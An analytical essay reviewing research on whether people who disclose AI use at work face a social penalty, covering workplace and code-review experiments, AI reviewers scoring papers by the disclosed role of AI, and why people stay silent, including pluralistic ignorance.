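A person's reputation at work depends on perceived competence and motivation as well as trust. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) examined these two qualities in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment. In the first, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or a conventional dashboard tool for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used.

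The second experiment tested whether such fears are justified. Its 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated the employees with AI help as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both of the other groups. The comparison with other kinds of help shows that the penalty isn't simply for needing help. Reif and colleagues wrote 384 versions of the description, varying the employee's age, gender and occupation, and the penalty didn't depend on any of these.

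Neither experiment directly measured a penalty for disclosure. In the second, participants learned about the AI use from the researchers' description, so the employee could not earn credit for honesty. Participants also saw no finished work that might have changed their minds. The results show how people react to AI use they know about, which is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how they react when someone discloses it.

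In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 then acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers knew that their own pay would depend on how the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't use it either. Those who used it often were more likely to prefer the daily users.

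In the last experiment, 1,006 participants judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to see AI users as lazy, and they rated them as a worse fit, especially for the manual task. For the digital task, which suited AI, the penalty disappeared and AI users came out slightly ahead. Some of the difference between tasks may be reasonable, since skill with a chatbot does little to help someone write notes by hand. But the difference makes it hard to argue that people simply dislike anyone who uses AI.

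Reif told Dolan that the evaluators were giving first impressions of people they didn't know, and that the penalty may be weaker for someone with a long-standing reputation for hard work. The engineer's head of department, who has read her reports for years, might react less strongly than these participants did. On the other hand, *d* values from a single rating don't measure what happens when colleagues interact every day. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that coworkers who stigmatize a colleague as dependent on AI also give that colleague less help.

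### The same code at two companies

Experiments at software companies are a closer test of a review process, because engineers there regularly judge one another's work. Two large experiments had different results. At one company most engineers had never used the available AI tool, while at the other almost everyone used AI.

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports average competence ratings of 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it on an 11-point scale (*d* = 0.31). Ratings of the code's quality didn't differ significantly.

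So the reviewers accepted that the code was equally good but gave its author less credit. This isn't necessarily bias, because code written with a model's help is weaker evidence of the author's own skill. That inference might be useful to a manager deciding on a promotion, but not to a reviewer deciding whether to accept the code.

The difference in the penalty for men and women is harder to defend. For the same code, women lost 0.83 points for using AI (*d* = 0.42) and men lost 0.41 (*d* = 0.21). Male reviewers who had never adopted the company's AI tool took 1.79 points off women who had supposedly used AI. Reviewers also assumed that women had contributed less of the AI-assisted code than men had (35% against 40%), but allowing for this didn't remove the gender gap in competence ratings. In an interview for HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'*, Gai says that male engineers aren't penalised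 at all, but the figures Çıtak reports show that they are, though less than women.

The penalty depended even more on whether the reviewers used AI themselves. Butler and colleagues report that reviewers who had adopted the tool imposed almost no penalty (*d* = 0.02), while those who hadn't imposed one of 0.46. The overall figure of 0.31 therefore depends on the mix of reviewers, and is about what one would expect if two-thirds of them were non-adopters. By the same calculation, the penalty in a company where 98% of reviewers use AI would be about 0.03, which hardly any experiment could detect.

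Butler and colleagues ran something close to that test at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Of the 447 engineers who took part, 97.8% said they used AI to generate code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, giving 1,788 reviews. Each piece had a fictional author, either a junior engineer ("Level 1") or a very senior one ("Principal"). The commit message, a short note describing the change, ended by stating whether AI had helped generate the code. The software combined authors, AI statements and code at random, and every reviewer saw two pieces labeled as AI-assisted and two labeled as written without AI.

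The AI label did not significantly change the author's competence rating (*d* = 0.07), and it had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, perceived laziness or willingness to recommend the author for a job. The 95% confidence interval for the label's effect on competence runs from a penalty of 0.13 to a bonus of 0.06 on the study's scale. The penalty that Acar and colleagues found would be about 0.28 on that scale, well outside the interval.

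Reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author had a junior title (Level 1), and they thought the author less skilful and more likely to give up easily. The title didn't change their hiring recommendations. Still, a label could clearly sway these reviewers, which makes their indifference to the AI label more convincing.

The study would be even more convincing if Butler and colleagues had checked whether each reviewer noticed the AI label. The label was plain text in the commit message, while the author's title stayed at the top of the screen throughout the review, so reviewers may have paid more attention to the title. There is some indirect evidence that they read the label. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the label said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author hadn't. But people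 can notice a label without commenting on it, so those counts don't show how many reviewers noticed it.

If some reviewers missed the label, the measured effect would be roughly the true effect multiplied by the share who noticed it. If 46% noticed, a true penalty of 0.28, the size Acar and colleagues measured, would shrink to 0.13, the edge of the confidence interval. If fewer noticed, the experiment couldn't rule out a penalty that large. It seems unlikely, but not impossible, that most professional reviewers would overlook a sentence in such a short message.

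The study is also limited to one American technology company, Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and employs most of the researchers. Butler and colleagues did not preregister it, and they kept the authors' gender ambiguous, so it can't show whether women at Microsoft would face a larger penalty. The experiment compared the AI label with an explicit denial of AI use, not with silence, and a denial may itself look odd where nearly everyone uses AI. The data are a year old. AI use has spread since, which might reduce the penalty further, but engineers now also hand whole tasks to agents, and the label described only assistance.

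### How AI reviewers respond to a disclosure

AI models may increasingly be the ones reading disclosures. Leysen and colleagues took 150 of their sampled ICLR submissions and replaced only the compulsory section on AI use. They wrote up to nine versions of that section for each paper, with claims ranging from no AI use to AI having done all the work. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers on a scale from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google, and the sixth was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible rating and writes no text.

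None of them significantly penalized disclosed assistance. When the statement described help with writing, coding or research, average ratings differed from those for the no-AI version by −0.07 to +0.13 points. Small effects remain possible, but no confidence interval extended more than 0.21 points below the no-AI rating.

The results changed when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text while the authors reviewed each step, which corresponds roughly to level 4. Three reviewers lowered their ratings significantly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered its ratings by 0.48 points when asked for a rating alone and by 0.32 when it wrote a review first. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its ratings by 0.19 and 0.13 respectively. Jev's most likely rating fell by 0.11 on average. The other three reviewers did not significantly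 penalise this statement, though two penalised some versions that named the agent's model. Every reviewer penalised the level 5 statement, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

Even a fraction of a point can change the decision on a paper near the cut-off. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's scores. They added a disclosure of an agent's work to one accepted paper at a time, with no AI use reported in any of the others. For the reviewers with significant penalties, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with disclosure than it would have been from a second review alone.

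One could defend the lower ratings by arguing that experiments run by an agent deserve more doubt. Leysen and colleagues answer that a reviewer with doubts should examine the evidence, code and data, whereas these reviewers marked down a paper they had just read without checking anything further. That is a good answer when the reviewer can check, but when there is no time to rerun an experiment, who ran it and how closely a person supervised are part of the evidence. A somewhat lower rating may then be reasonable, but it is unreasonable to lower the ratings only of authors who disclose the agent's role.

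The experiment also can't show exactly what the reviewers objected to, because Leysen and colleagues used only one wording for each level. Of the statements that described AI use, only the level 5 statement didn't say that the authors took responsibility for the content. Reviewers may have penalized it partly for that omission, which would be a reasonable concern.

The tolerance for assistance also may not carry over to other kinds of text. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (*Penalizing Transparency?*, 2025) found that both people and language models rated a news article lower when it included a note that AI tools had helped create it. The models favoured articles attributed to women or Black authors only when there was no disclosure. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes human reviewers' ratings of scientific papers.

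### Will the penalty fade?

Butler and colleagues expect the penalty to fade where AI use becomes ordinary. They read Schilke and Reimann as predicting that it will persist, but in a statement published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

A good deal of evidence suggests that the penalty for disclosing AI use persists. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Participants rated a text lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped with it. The effect was negative and significant in 14 of the 16 experiments, according to *The authenticity penalty*, a magazine summary of the research. The penalty may not fade with a younger generation either. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties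 in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and the effect was stronger among younger participants.

The evidence that the penalty for disclosure might fade comes from the hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, the AI adopters in the study by Acar and colleagues, and the engineers at Microsoft. In all three cases, people who used AI were more tolerant of others who did. But EGADE reports that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use reduced the penalty in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, and Zhu and Molnar found only a slight reduction among frequent users.

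These findings conflict less than they seem, because using AI in general is different from using it for the kind of work being judged. The adopters studied by Acar and colleagues had used an AI coding tool and were judging code. Someone might use AI for code every day and still be hurt by an AI-written thank-you from a close friend. If the penalty comes from a sense of what is proper, as Schilke and Reimann argue, it should fade task by task as people come to accept AI for each one. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which questioned people in three waves, found some sign of this. Participants increasingly accepted AI as a legitimate professional tool but reaffirmed that using it for an academic thesis crosses an ethical line.

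Another difficulty is that people choose whether to use AI. Only 41% of the engineers at the company studied by Acar and colleagues had tried the tool after a year, and those who already thought well of AI users may have been the first to try it. If so, persuading the rest to use it wouldn't necessarily change how they judge their colleagues. The Microsoft result is less open to this problem because almost no non-users were left there, but Microsoft also differs from the other company in many ways besides AI use. Running the experiment in one company before and after adoption would give much better evidence.

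The penalty for disclosing AI assistance looks more likely to fade for routine technical work, and more likely to persist for creative and personal writing or for tests of someone's own ability. The table lists the conditions that help predict a penalty in a particular review.

| Condition | Penalty more likely | Penalty less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The judges' own habits | They don't use AI for this kind of work | They use AI for the same work |
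| What the work should show | Its maker's ability, effort or feelings | Whether the result is sound |
| The AI's part | An agent did most of it, or AI did everything | AI assisted and a person clearly remained in charge |
| What readers assume without a label | A person did the work alone | AI may well have been involved |
| The maker's standing | Colleagues already doubt people like them | Colleagues know and respect their work |

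The first condition has the best support among human judges. The evidence on whether it matters how much the AI contributed is more mixed. Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when AI was used only for proofreading, but Butler and colleagues describe an older experiment in which the machine had worked alone, and software engineers rejected changes more often when they were labelled as machine-made than as human-made. So far, Reif has only suggested that a good reputation helps.

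Readers' assumptions about unlabeled text may matter most in a field where AI use is spreading but not yet universal. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted AI-written text less in settings where they believed only some of the content was AI-generated. If that holds more widely, the loss of trust could grow during the early spread of AI and shrink only later.

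Disclosure can even help when readers are already wondering whether AI was involved. In an experiment that Leysen and colleagues describe, from *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one generated by a model and one edited by a model. Experts who knew how each version was produced rated all three higher than experts who had to guess. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* explains that readers without a disclosure speculated about where the text came from, and that disclosure ended this speculation. The fully AI-written version still scored lowest on quality and trust.

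Suppose the engineer tells her head of department that a model drafted the background chapter of her pump report. If he uses AI for his own reports and only wants to know whether the pumps need replacing, she probably has little to lose. She has more to lose if he is also using the report to decide whether she is ready for promotion. If an agent did the analysis, the results from AI reviewers suggest that even someone who accepts ordinary assistance might penalize her, but confirming this would take experiments with human reviewers in a workplace where agents are common.

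An organisation can measure its own disclosure penalty by randomly assigning its reviewers labelled or unlabelled copies of sample work. If each reviewer rates one copy, an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of size *d* requires about 16 ÷ *d*² reviewers per version. That is about 175 per version for a penalty of 0.3 and 1,600 for a penalty of 0.1. Having each person review several pieces, as Butler and colleagues did, reduces the number needed. A small department that finds no significant difference among 20 reviewers has therefore learned very little about whether its staff can safely disclose.

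## Finding the other reasons people stay silent

A disclosure penalty gives people a reason to hide their AI use, but they may stay silent for other reasons. Some say nothing because nobody asked, or because they can't tell what the rules require. Others benefit from keeping quiet. Anyone running a review process needs to know which reason applies, because a promise not to think less of AI users won't help people who don't understand the disclosure form.

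### What people do when an evaluator can see their AI use

The most direct evidence of image concern, which means changing one's behaviour because of how it will look to others, comes from a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025). Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them $10 each to label 50 blurred images. For each image, workers chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, and then saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time. If the recommendation differed from their answer, they could switch. Almog told the workers that 30% would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist.

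Almog randomly assigned the workers to three conditions. In the private condition, the specialist would see only each worker's final accuracy. In the public condition, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. In the third condition, the specialist would see the same information as in the public one, but Almog also reassured workers that the specialist knew all the candidates had passed a careful screening and had a solid record on Upwork. Workers in all three conditions knew that the specialist would score them on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI. Relying on the AI should therefore not have been embarrassing, especially as no worker alone was more accurate than the AI.

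Workers still relied on the AI less when the specialist could see. They switched to its answer on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% in the private condition, and their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also didn't get better at choosing which advice to reject. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the private group's data, the remaining benefit from AI was almost identical to that in the public groups.

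Almog's model of the decision shows why accuracy suffers. If only accuracy counts, a worker should switch whenever her own chance of being right, *p*, is lower than the AI's, *κ*. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for relying on AI, she should switch only when

*p* < *κ* − *λ*

Here *λ* is the penalty she expects for each switch, measured in correct answers. When *p* lies between the two thresholds, she keeps her own answer even though she knows the AI's is more likely to be right.

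Almog then had 93 returning workers from the public conditions act as evaluators. Each scored 20 profiles showing a worker's accuracy and reliance on AI, and could earn more if the workers they rated highly did well in the second job. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point out of 100, while each additional point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Some penalty may be reasonable, because when two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more images right alone. But workers would have the same AI in the second job, so unaided skill should have mattered much less than these evaluators assumed.

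With a *λ* of 0.36, a worker should keep any answer she is more than 49% sure of (0.85 − 0.36). If only accuracy mattered, the threshold would be 85%. Workers in the public conditions still seem to have overreacted. By the evaluators' weights, switching 4.3 points less often would have gained them about 1.5 points, but the accuracy they lost would have lowered their score by 2.7. The specialist may have been harsher than the workers were, but the workers had no evidence of that.

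They seem to have been most afraid of looking unsure of their own judgment. After the task, Almog let each worker choose one sentence for the public feedback on their Upwork profile. The options were that they worked hard, were skilled or had confidence in their judgment. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% in the public groups, who expected the feedback to show whether they had used AI more than average, although effort remained the most popular choice. Almog had warned them that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which probably heightened their concern, but hadn't told them which quality an employer would doubt.

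Workers who received the reassurance cut their switching by 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for those in the ordinary public condition, a difference well within chance. Workers often said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. But the message praised their records and didn't say that relying on AI was welcome. General praise from a manager is therefore unlikely to help, though other kinds of reassurance might.

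The fear doesn't depend on money either. A companion experiment in Almog's *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) gave 220 people a similar task that ended with a short video call. Half of them expected the caller to go over how much they had used AI. That half used AI 4.5 points less than the others and were 2.7 points less accurate, even though the caller's impression couldn't affect their pay.

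Neither experiment measured lying. The software recorded every switch, so people could look less reliant on AI only by relying on it less. The engineer writing a pump report could instead use AI as much as she likes and not mention it. Image concern probably leads many people to do that, but these experiments don't show it. The closest evidence is that about 30% of workers in the public conditions, when Almog gave them the choice, asked him to leave their AI use out of the feedback. The results suggest that an employer who makes AI use visible, for example by logging it, may change how people work. Relying on AI less reduces accuracy when the AI is better than the people using it, though it might help when the AI is worse.

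### When nobody asks

Many people don't disclose AI use because they don't think they need to. In the experiment with hypothetical reading and writing situations, Fang and colleagues found that the odds of calling disclosure necessary were 79.7% lower for writers than for readers. If half of the readers called it necessary, for example, about 17% of writers would.

But this estimate applies to texts on which the AI took the lead, which is where writers and readers mostly disagree. In Fang and colleagues' statistical model, the coefficient for taking the writer's position is −1.593, and deliberately steering the AI towards a goal adds 1.547. The sum is −0.046, so the odds for writers who steered the AI were only about 5% lower than for readers.

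Fang and colleagues suggest two explanations. People tend to credit good results to themselves, so writers may underestimate what the AI contributed. They may also stop noticing AI because so much ordinary software includes it. The experiment didn't test either explanation. It did test whether the writer's effort mattered and found no detectable effect, so authors shouldn't expect readers to accept hours of careful prompting as a reason not to disclose AI use.

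Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, found a similar gap between freelancers and their clients. Of the 41 freelancers they interviewed, 16 disclosed AI use only if the client asked, nine disclosed it while stressing that they had stayed in control, eight decided case by case, five were open from the start, and three avoided disclosure. Most freelancers who held back did so because they thought raising the subject was unnecessary or even awkward, not because they feared how clients would react. One compared it to discussing with your boss which software you use for email.

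Many freelancers also assumed their clients already knew they used AI. In a survey of 100 workers, nearly two-thirds believed clients could usually recognise AI use from the work. The 145 clients surveyed rated their confidence in doing so at 3.11 out of 5, barely above the midpoint. A freelancer may therefore take a client's silence as permission when the client hasn't noticed the AI use. About 26% of clients expected workers to volunteer their AI use, but fewer than 9% of workers said they would.

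These answers may understate fear, since it is easier to tell an interviewer that disclosure is unnecessary than to admit being afraid. Some freelancers also stayed silent after weighing the risk. They knew that a client who objected to AI might end the contract or demand a refund, but the freelancer whose words gave the study its title thought the benefits of AI far outweighed the risk of meeting one of the few such clients. Still, the simplest remedy for people who wait to be asked is to ask them on the form, which also spares them the awkwardness of raising the subject.

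### Rules that people read differently

A question or a rule helps only if people understand it the same way. Hwang and colleagues collected the clients' AI policies and asked another 100 freelancers what each one allowed. The freelancers thought restrictive policies allowed more AI use than the clients intended, and permissive policies allowed less. Policies that allowed AI for only "minor" or "major" tasks caused the most confusion about particular uses. For example, freelancers generally considered drafting an email a minor task, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Some policies against AI still permitted it for administrative work or drafting, and others told workers to use common sense.

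Clients and freelancers also disagreed about disclosure. When clients allowed AI for some tasks, most thought disclosure was unnecessary, but about half of the freelancers thought they had to disclose their AI use without being asked. When clients banned AI, they expected anyone who used it anyway to say so, but freelancers often saw a ban as a reason to stay silent, because disclosure would only confirm that they had broken it.

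When asked how they would use AI under each policy, the freelancers described plans that matched what they thought it allowed. This suggests that much rule-breaking comes from misunderstanding, though overworked people may also break rules they understand. Freelancers who had worked under an explicit AI policy before were better at interpreting a new one.

Unclear rules can also make people more afraid of being judged. *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026), a study of students learning English for academic purposes, found that uncertainty about AI policies contributed to fear of negative evaluation, which discouraged disclosure. Several students said they hesitated to disclose because nobody had told them how much AI help was acceptable. According to *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026), such pressures often lead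 students to disclose cautiously and selectively instead of saying nothing. Brief, guarded answers on a disclosure form may therefore reflect confusion as much as dishonesty.

### Lost credit and kept advantages

People who are confident in their work may still worry that readers will give AI the credit for it. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) call this "credit erasure". They asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. Pride in the work didn't reliably make respondents willing to disclose AI use. Some feared that if they did, others would assume they had done no work or that AI had written nearly all of their code. Respondents generally preferred to explain how they had used AI rather than apply a simple label.

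Concern about credit can also encourage disclosure. The respondents most willing to disclose didn't want praise for work AI had done. Wei and colleagues received only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users they reached through their own networks and social media, so the survey can't show how common either attitude is. But the fear of losing credit has some basis. In one of the code-review experiments, engineers rated AI-assisted code as highly as other code but thought less of its author.

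Other people stay silent because they gain from it. Braun (2025), in *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses*, reports that some see hidden AI use as a "secret advantage" over their peers. Others may gain free time. According to the news site Hvylya, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School says that some employees "quietly work 90% less" and see no reason to volunteer the fact, while others don't trust their employer to share the gains. In a Gusto payroll company survey described in EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily*, 24% of US employees believed that their company profited from their AI use while they saw no financial benefit. The survey also found that 45% had used AI at work without telling their supervisors, but it doesn't show whether the employees who saw no benefit were the ones who kept quiet.

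Cullen, Li and Li (2025) come closer to testing this motive in *Labor as Capital*. They showed 1,039 employed Americans a video about what AI can do at work. One version explained that employers can train AI systems on records of what their employees do, and the other left this out. People who saw the explanation were less willing to document their work or record a demonstration of it. Those who had useful work information in their private messages or personal AI prompt history were 6.38% less willing to share any of it with their employer if they had seen the explanation.

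That is a modest effect on what people said they would do, and it concerns sharing know-how, not admitting to AI use. But the two are related, because a prompt history shows both. In Cullen and colleagues' model, the knowledge workers share helps the firm manage without them, which weakens their position when they next negotiate pay, so it can be rational to hold some back. The engineer may have a similar reason if she has worked out how to produce a pump report in half the time. Once she explains her method, her department might expect twice as many reports.

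### How people talk themselves out of disclosing

People with any of these motives can under-report AI use and still think of themselves as honest. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes several ways scholars might do this. Loi's account is an argument about incentives, not a study of scholars' behavior, but it is easy to apply to other work.

Suppose the engineer spends two hours discussing with a model whether repairing the pumps would be enough, then writes every sentence of her report herself. The submission form asks whether AI gave "substantial" help. The word is vague, so she can resolve any doubt in her own favour. She may remember the discussion as preliminary work that her later work replaced, even though her recommendation came out of it. She may also compare herself with a colleague who forwards an agent's reports unread, and conclude that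 her own use hardly counts. She would have answered differently if she had compared herself with an engineer who used no AI.

If she does disclose, she can still be vague, for example by saying that she consulted AI tools during drafting. Similarly, in Hwang and colleagues' interviews, freelancers who disclosed only when asked usually kept to general statements, such as that they had used AI as a helper. Some of the more open freelancers compared it to a calculator or spell-checker.

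Loi also argues that the pressure to under-report is greatest for the most important work, because a disclosure is permanent and any stigma affects how people first receive the work. He acknowledges having no data for this. The opposite is also possible, since important work attracts more scrutiny, which makes hidden AI use more likely to be discovered.

Stricter demands for openness won't prevent this kind of reasoning if they are worded as vaguely as before. "Did a model suggest or test any of your conclusions?" is harder to evade than "Did AI give substantial help?", and it doesn't require the engineer to decide how her AI use compares with anyone else's.

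### Telling the reasons apart

If a manager asks people why they don't disclose AI use, many will give whichever reason sounds most respectable. Describing a realistic case and asking what they would do works better. In the engineer's department, the manager could ask, "A model drafted the background chapter of your report. Would you say so if the form didn't ask?" The manager can then change one circumstance at a time and see which change adds the most yes answers. Finding out whether the rules are unclear takes a different kind of question, because people can be confident about a rule they have misunderstood.

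| Possible reason | Question to ask | Answer that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of judgment | Would you disclose it if the only reader were a checker with no say in your pay or promotion? | Many more people say yes | Keep disclosures away from those who appraise staff, and have senior people disclose their own AI use |
| Unclear rules | Which of these five uses of AI do our rules require you to disclose? | Colleagues disagree with one another | Give examples of what to disclose and what to leave out |
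| Lost credit | Would you disclose it if the form also asked what you decided, wrote and checked yourself? | Many more people say yes | Replace the yes-or-no box with a short account of who did what |
| Lost advantage | Would you disclose it if you could keep the time you saved and nobody could use your prompts to replace you? | Many more people say yes | Agree in writing what happens to saved time, targets and prompts |

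If most people say yes to the original question, the main problem may be that nobody has asked before, and adding a question to the form may be enough. The manager should also show the five examples to the reviewers. If the engineers agree with one another but not with the reviewers, they probably don't realise what reviewers want to know, so the department should explain how reviewers use the information.

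The survey should be anonymous, and the order of the questions should vary from person to person so that one answer doesn't always influence the next. People may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. In a group of 20, a difference of two or three answers means little. The results can help the department decide which remedy to try first, and it can then check whether disclosures become more common or more detailed.

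When people hide their AI use because they fear judgment, seeing others use AI openly may help more than praise. Atlassian, a workplace software company that ran an experiment with 961 American knowledge workers in 2026, recommends that leaders use AI visibly and that organisations reward results over appearances. In *Stuck in a Spiral*, 8 of the 19 computing students said they felt comfortable sharing their AI use with close friends or where others were already using AI openly.

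A remedy for lost advantage needs to cover the whole group. Most workers Cullen and colleagues asked wanted the right to sell their own work data, but in the model this can leave workers worse off. One person's data can partly replace another's, so each worker who sells makes it easier for the firm to do without the rest. In the model, a collective agreement avoids this problem and leaves both workers and the firm better off than without AI. A department would therefore do better to agree on one policy for everyone's prompts and saved time than to make private deals with its most skilled AI users.

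People may well have more than one reason for staying silent. If so, clarifying the rules first makes sense, because it takes little effort and confusion about the rules can itself make people afraid of being judged. Asking the questions again a few months later would show how much of the fear remains.

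## Checking whether people misread the norm, and correcting it

People who hide AI use because they fear judgment may be right about how others would react. In that case, reassurance would mislead them, and the organisation needs to change how it judges AI use. But accurate information might be enough to make them more open if they are wrong. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what the others privately think and follow a norm that few of them support.

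### Fraternity votes and campus drinking

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who wrote in 1924 about an "illusion of universality of opinions". Allport reasoned that people need to know what their peers think but have to infer it from limited evidence, which can mislead them. He and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book. Katz had surveyed students at Syracuse University, where most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities but consistently voted to exclude them. Those who had no objection wrongly believed that most members did.

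Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* points out that part of a gap like this may come from how people present themselves in a survey. If the fraternity members claimed to be more tolerant than they were, their guesses about each other may have been more accurate than their answers about themselves. People who say in a survey that they don't mind colleagues using AI may also be overstating their tolerance.

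The best-known later work is about alcohol. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarises four studies of Princeton students that Prentice and Miller published in 1993. Students rated how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. The two averages would have been about the same if students had understood one another correctly, but they rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another.

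One of the four studies followed students through a semester and found that the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, while the women's didn't. Another found that students who felt out of step with their peers showed signs of alienation from the university. A misread norm can therefore become real as people adopt it. If engineers wrongly believe that their colleagues look down on AI use, some may start to look down on it themselves.

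### Why silence looks like agreement

People in a large group see only some of its members, and the most visible ones may be unusual. Miller describes research on prisons in which the guards and prisoners with the most hardline views tended to make themselves spokespeople, so everyone else overestimated how hardline their own side was. A senior engineer who mocks AI-written reports at every meeting could have a similar effect on a department.

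Even in a small group, where everyone is visible, people may be hiding what they think. For example, students who don't understand a lecture often don't ask questions, for fear of looking stupid. Each sees that nobody else has raised a hand and concludes that the others have understood. Miller describes an experiment in which confused participants didn't ask for help with an assignment. They said fear of embarrassment had stopped them, but thought the others had stayed silent because they weren't confused.

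People make this mistake partly because they can feel their own embarrassment but can't see anyone else's. They also overestimate how much their feelings show. A student who thinks she looks puzzled and sees calm faces around her has reason to think she is the only one who is lost.

AI use is even easier to hide than confusion. If the engineer reads 20 of her colleagues' reports and none mentions AI, she may conclude that her colleagues don't use it or don't approve of it, though some may have used it and kept quiet for the same reason she does. Her own report doesn't mention AI either, so it becomes evidence for the next reader. Reading more reports won't correct her mistake because, as Miller argues, seeing more people helps when the first few were unrepresentative, but not when everyone is hiding the same thing.

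### The four measurements

A perceived norm is what a person believes others do or approve of. To find out whether that belief is wrong, a manager needs to measure what people do and approve of, and what they believe others do and approve of.

| | The person's own answer | The person's guess about others |
|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | Did a model draft any part of your last report? | For how many of your ten colleagues would the answer be yes? |
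| **Approval** | Would you think less of a colleague who disclosed this? | How many of your ten colleagues would think less of one who did? |

The average of the answers in the first column is the actual norm, and the average of the guesses is the perceived norm. Schroeder and Prentice stress that pluralistic ignorance about drinking is a mistake about how much other students approve of drinking, not how much they drink. Pluralistic ignorance about disclosure is likewise a gap between the two averages in the bottom row of the table. People can be badly wrong about how many colleagues use AI and still be right about how those colleagues would react to a disclosure.

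The questions should be about the same use of AI and the same audience, because someone may accept a model drafting a background chapter but not a recommendation. The approval questions should also cover disclosing AI use, because some people who dislike AI will still respect a colleague for being open about it.

Suppose the engineer's department has ten people. Eight would accept a disclosure that a model drafted part of a report, and two would think less of the author. Each of the ten believes that only three would accept it, so perceived acceptance is 30% and actual acceptance is 80%, a gap of 50 percentage points. If the engineer is one of the eight, she counts herself among the three, so she expects two of her nine colleagues to accept her disclosure when seven would. If everyone discloses only when they expect at least half of their colleagues to accept it, nobody discloses.

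Now suppose only three of the ten would accept disclosure, and everyone knows it. Again, nobody discloses. A manager can't tell the two departments apart by counting disclosures, but can by asking the approval questions.

### What surveys about AI have measured

Most figures on misread AI norms concern what people do, and they show both overestimates and underestimates. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College, a small liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. On average, students believed that 65.2% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. In fact, 61.6% said they used it at least occasionally, meaning a few times a month.

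That looks like a slight overestimate, but the answer depends on what "regularly" means. If it includes students who used AI only a few times a semester, 82.5% were users and the average guess was 17 points too low. If it means at least a few times a week, about 37% were users and the guess was 28 points too high. Students may also have under-reported their own use, as they probably did in Chicago, and even a little under-reporting could turn the slight overestimate into an underestimate.

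Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, concluded that people overestimate others' use of AI tools that alter messages, voices or video. They asked 765 Americans to rate the likelihood of such use from 0 to 100. Participants who rated their own likelihood gave an average of 40, while those who rated other people's gave 71. A survey of 477 people in the UK found a similar difference. But neither survey measured actual use, so participants may have judged others accurately and underestimated their own use.

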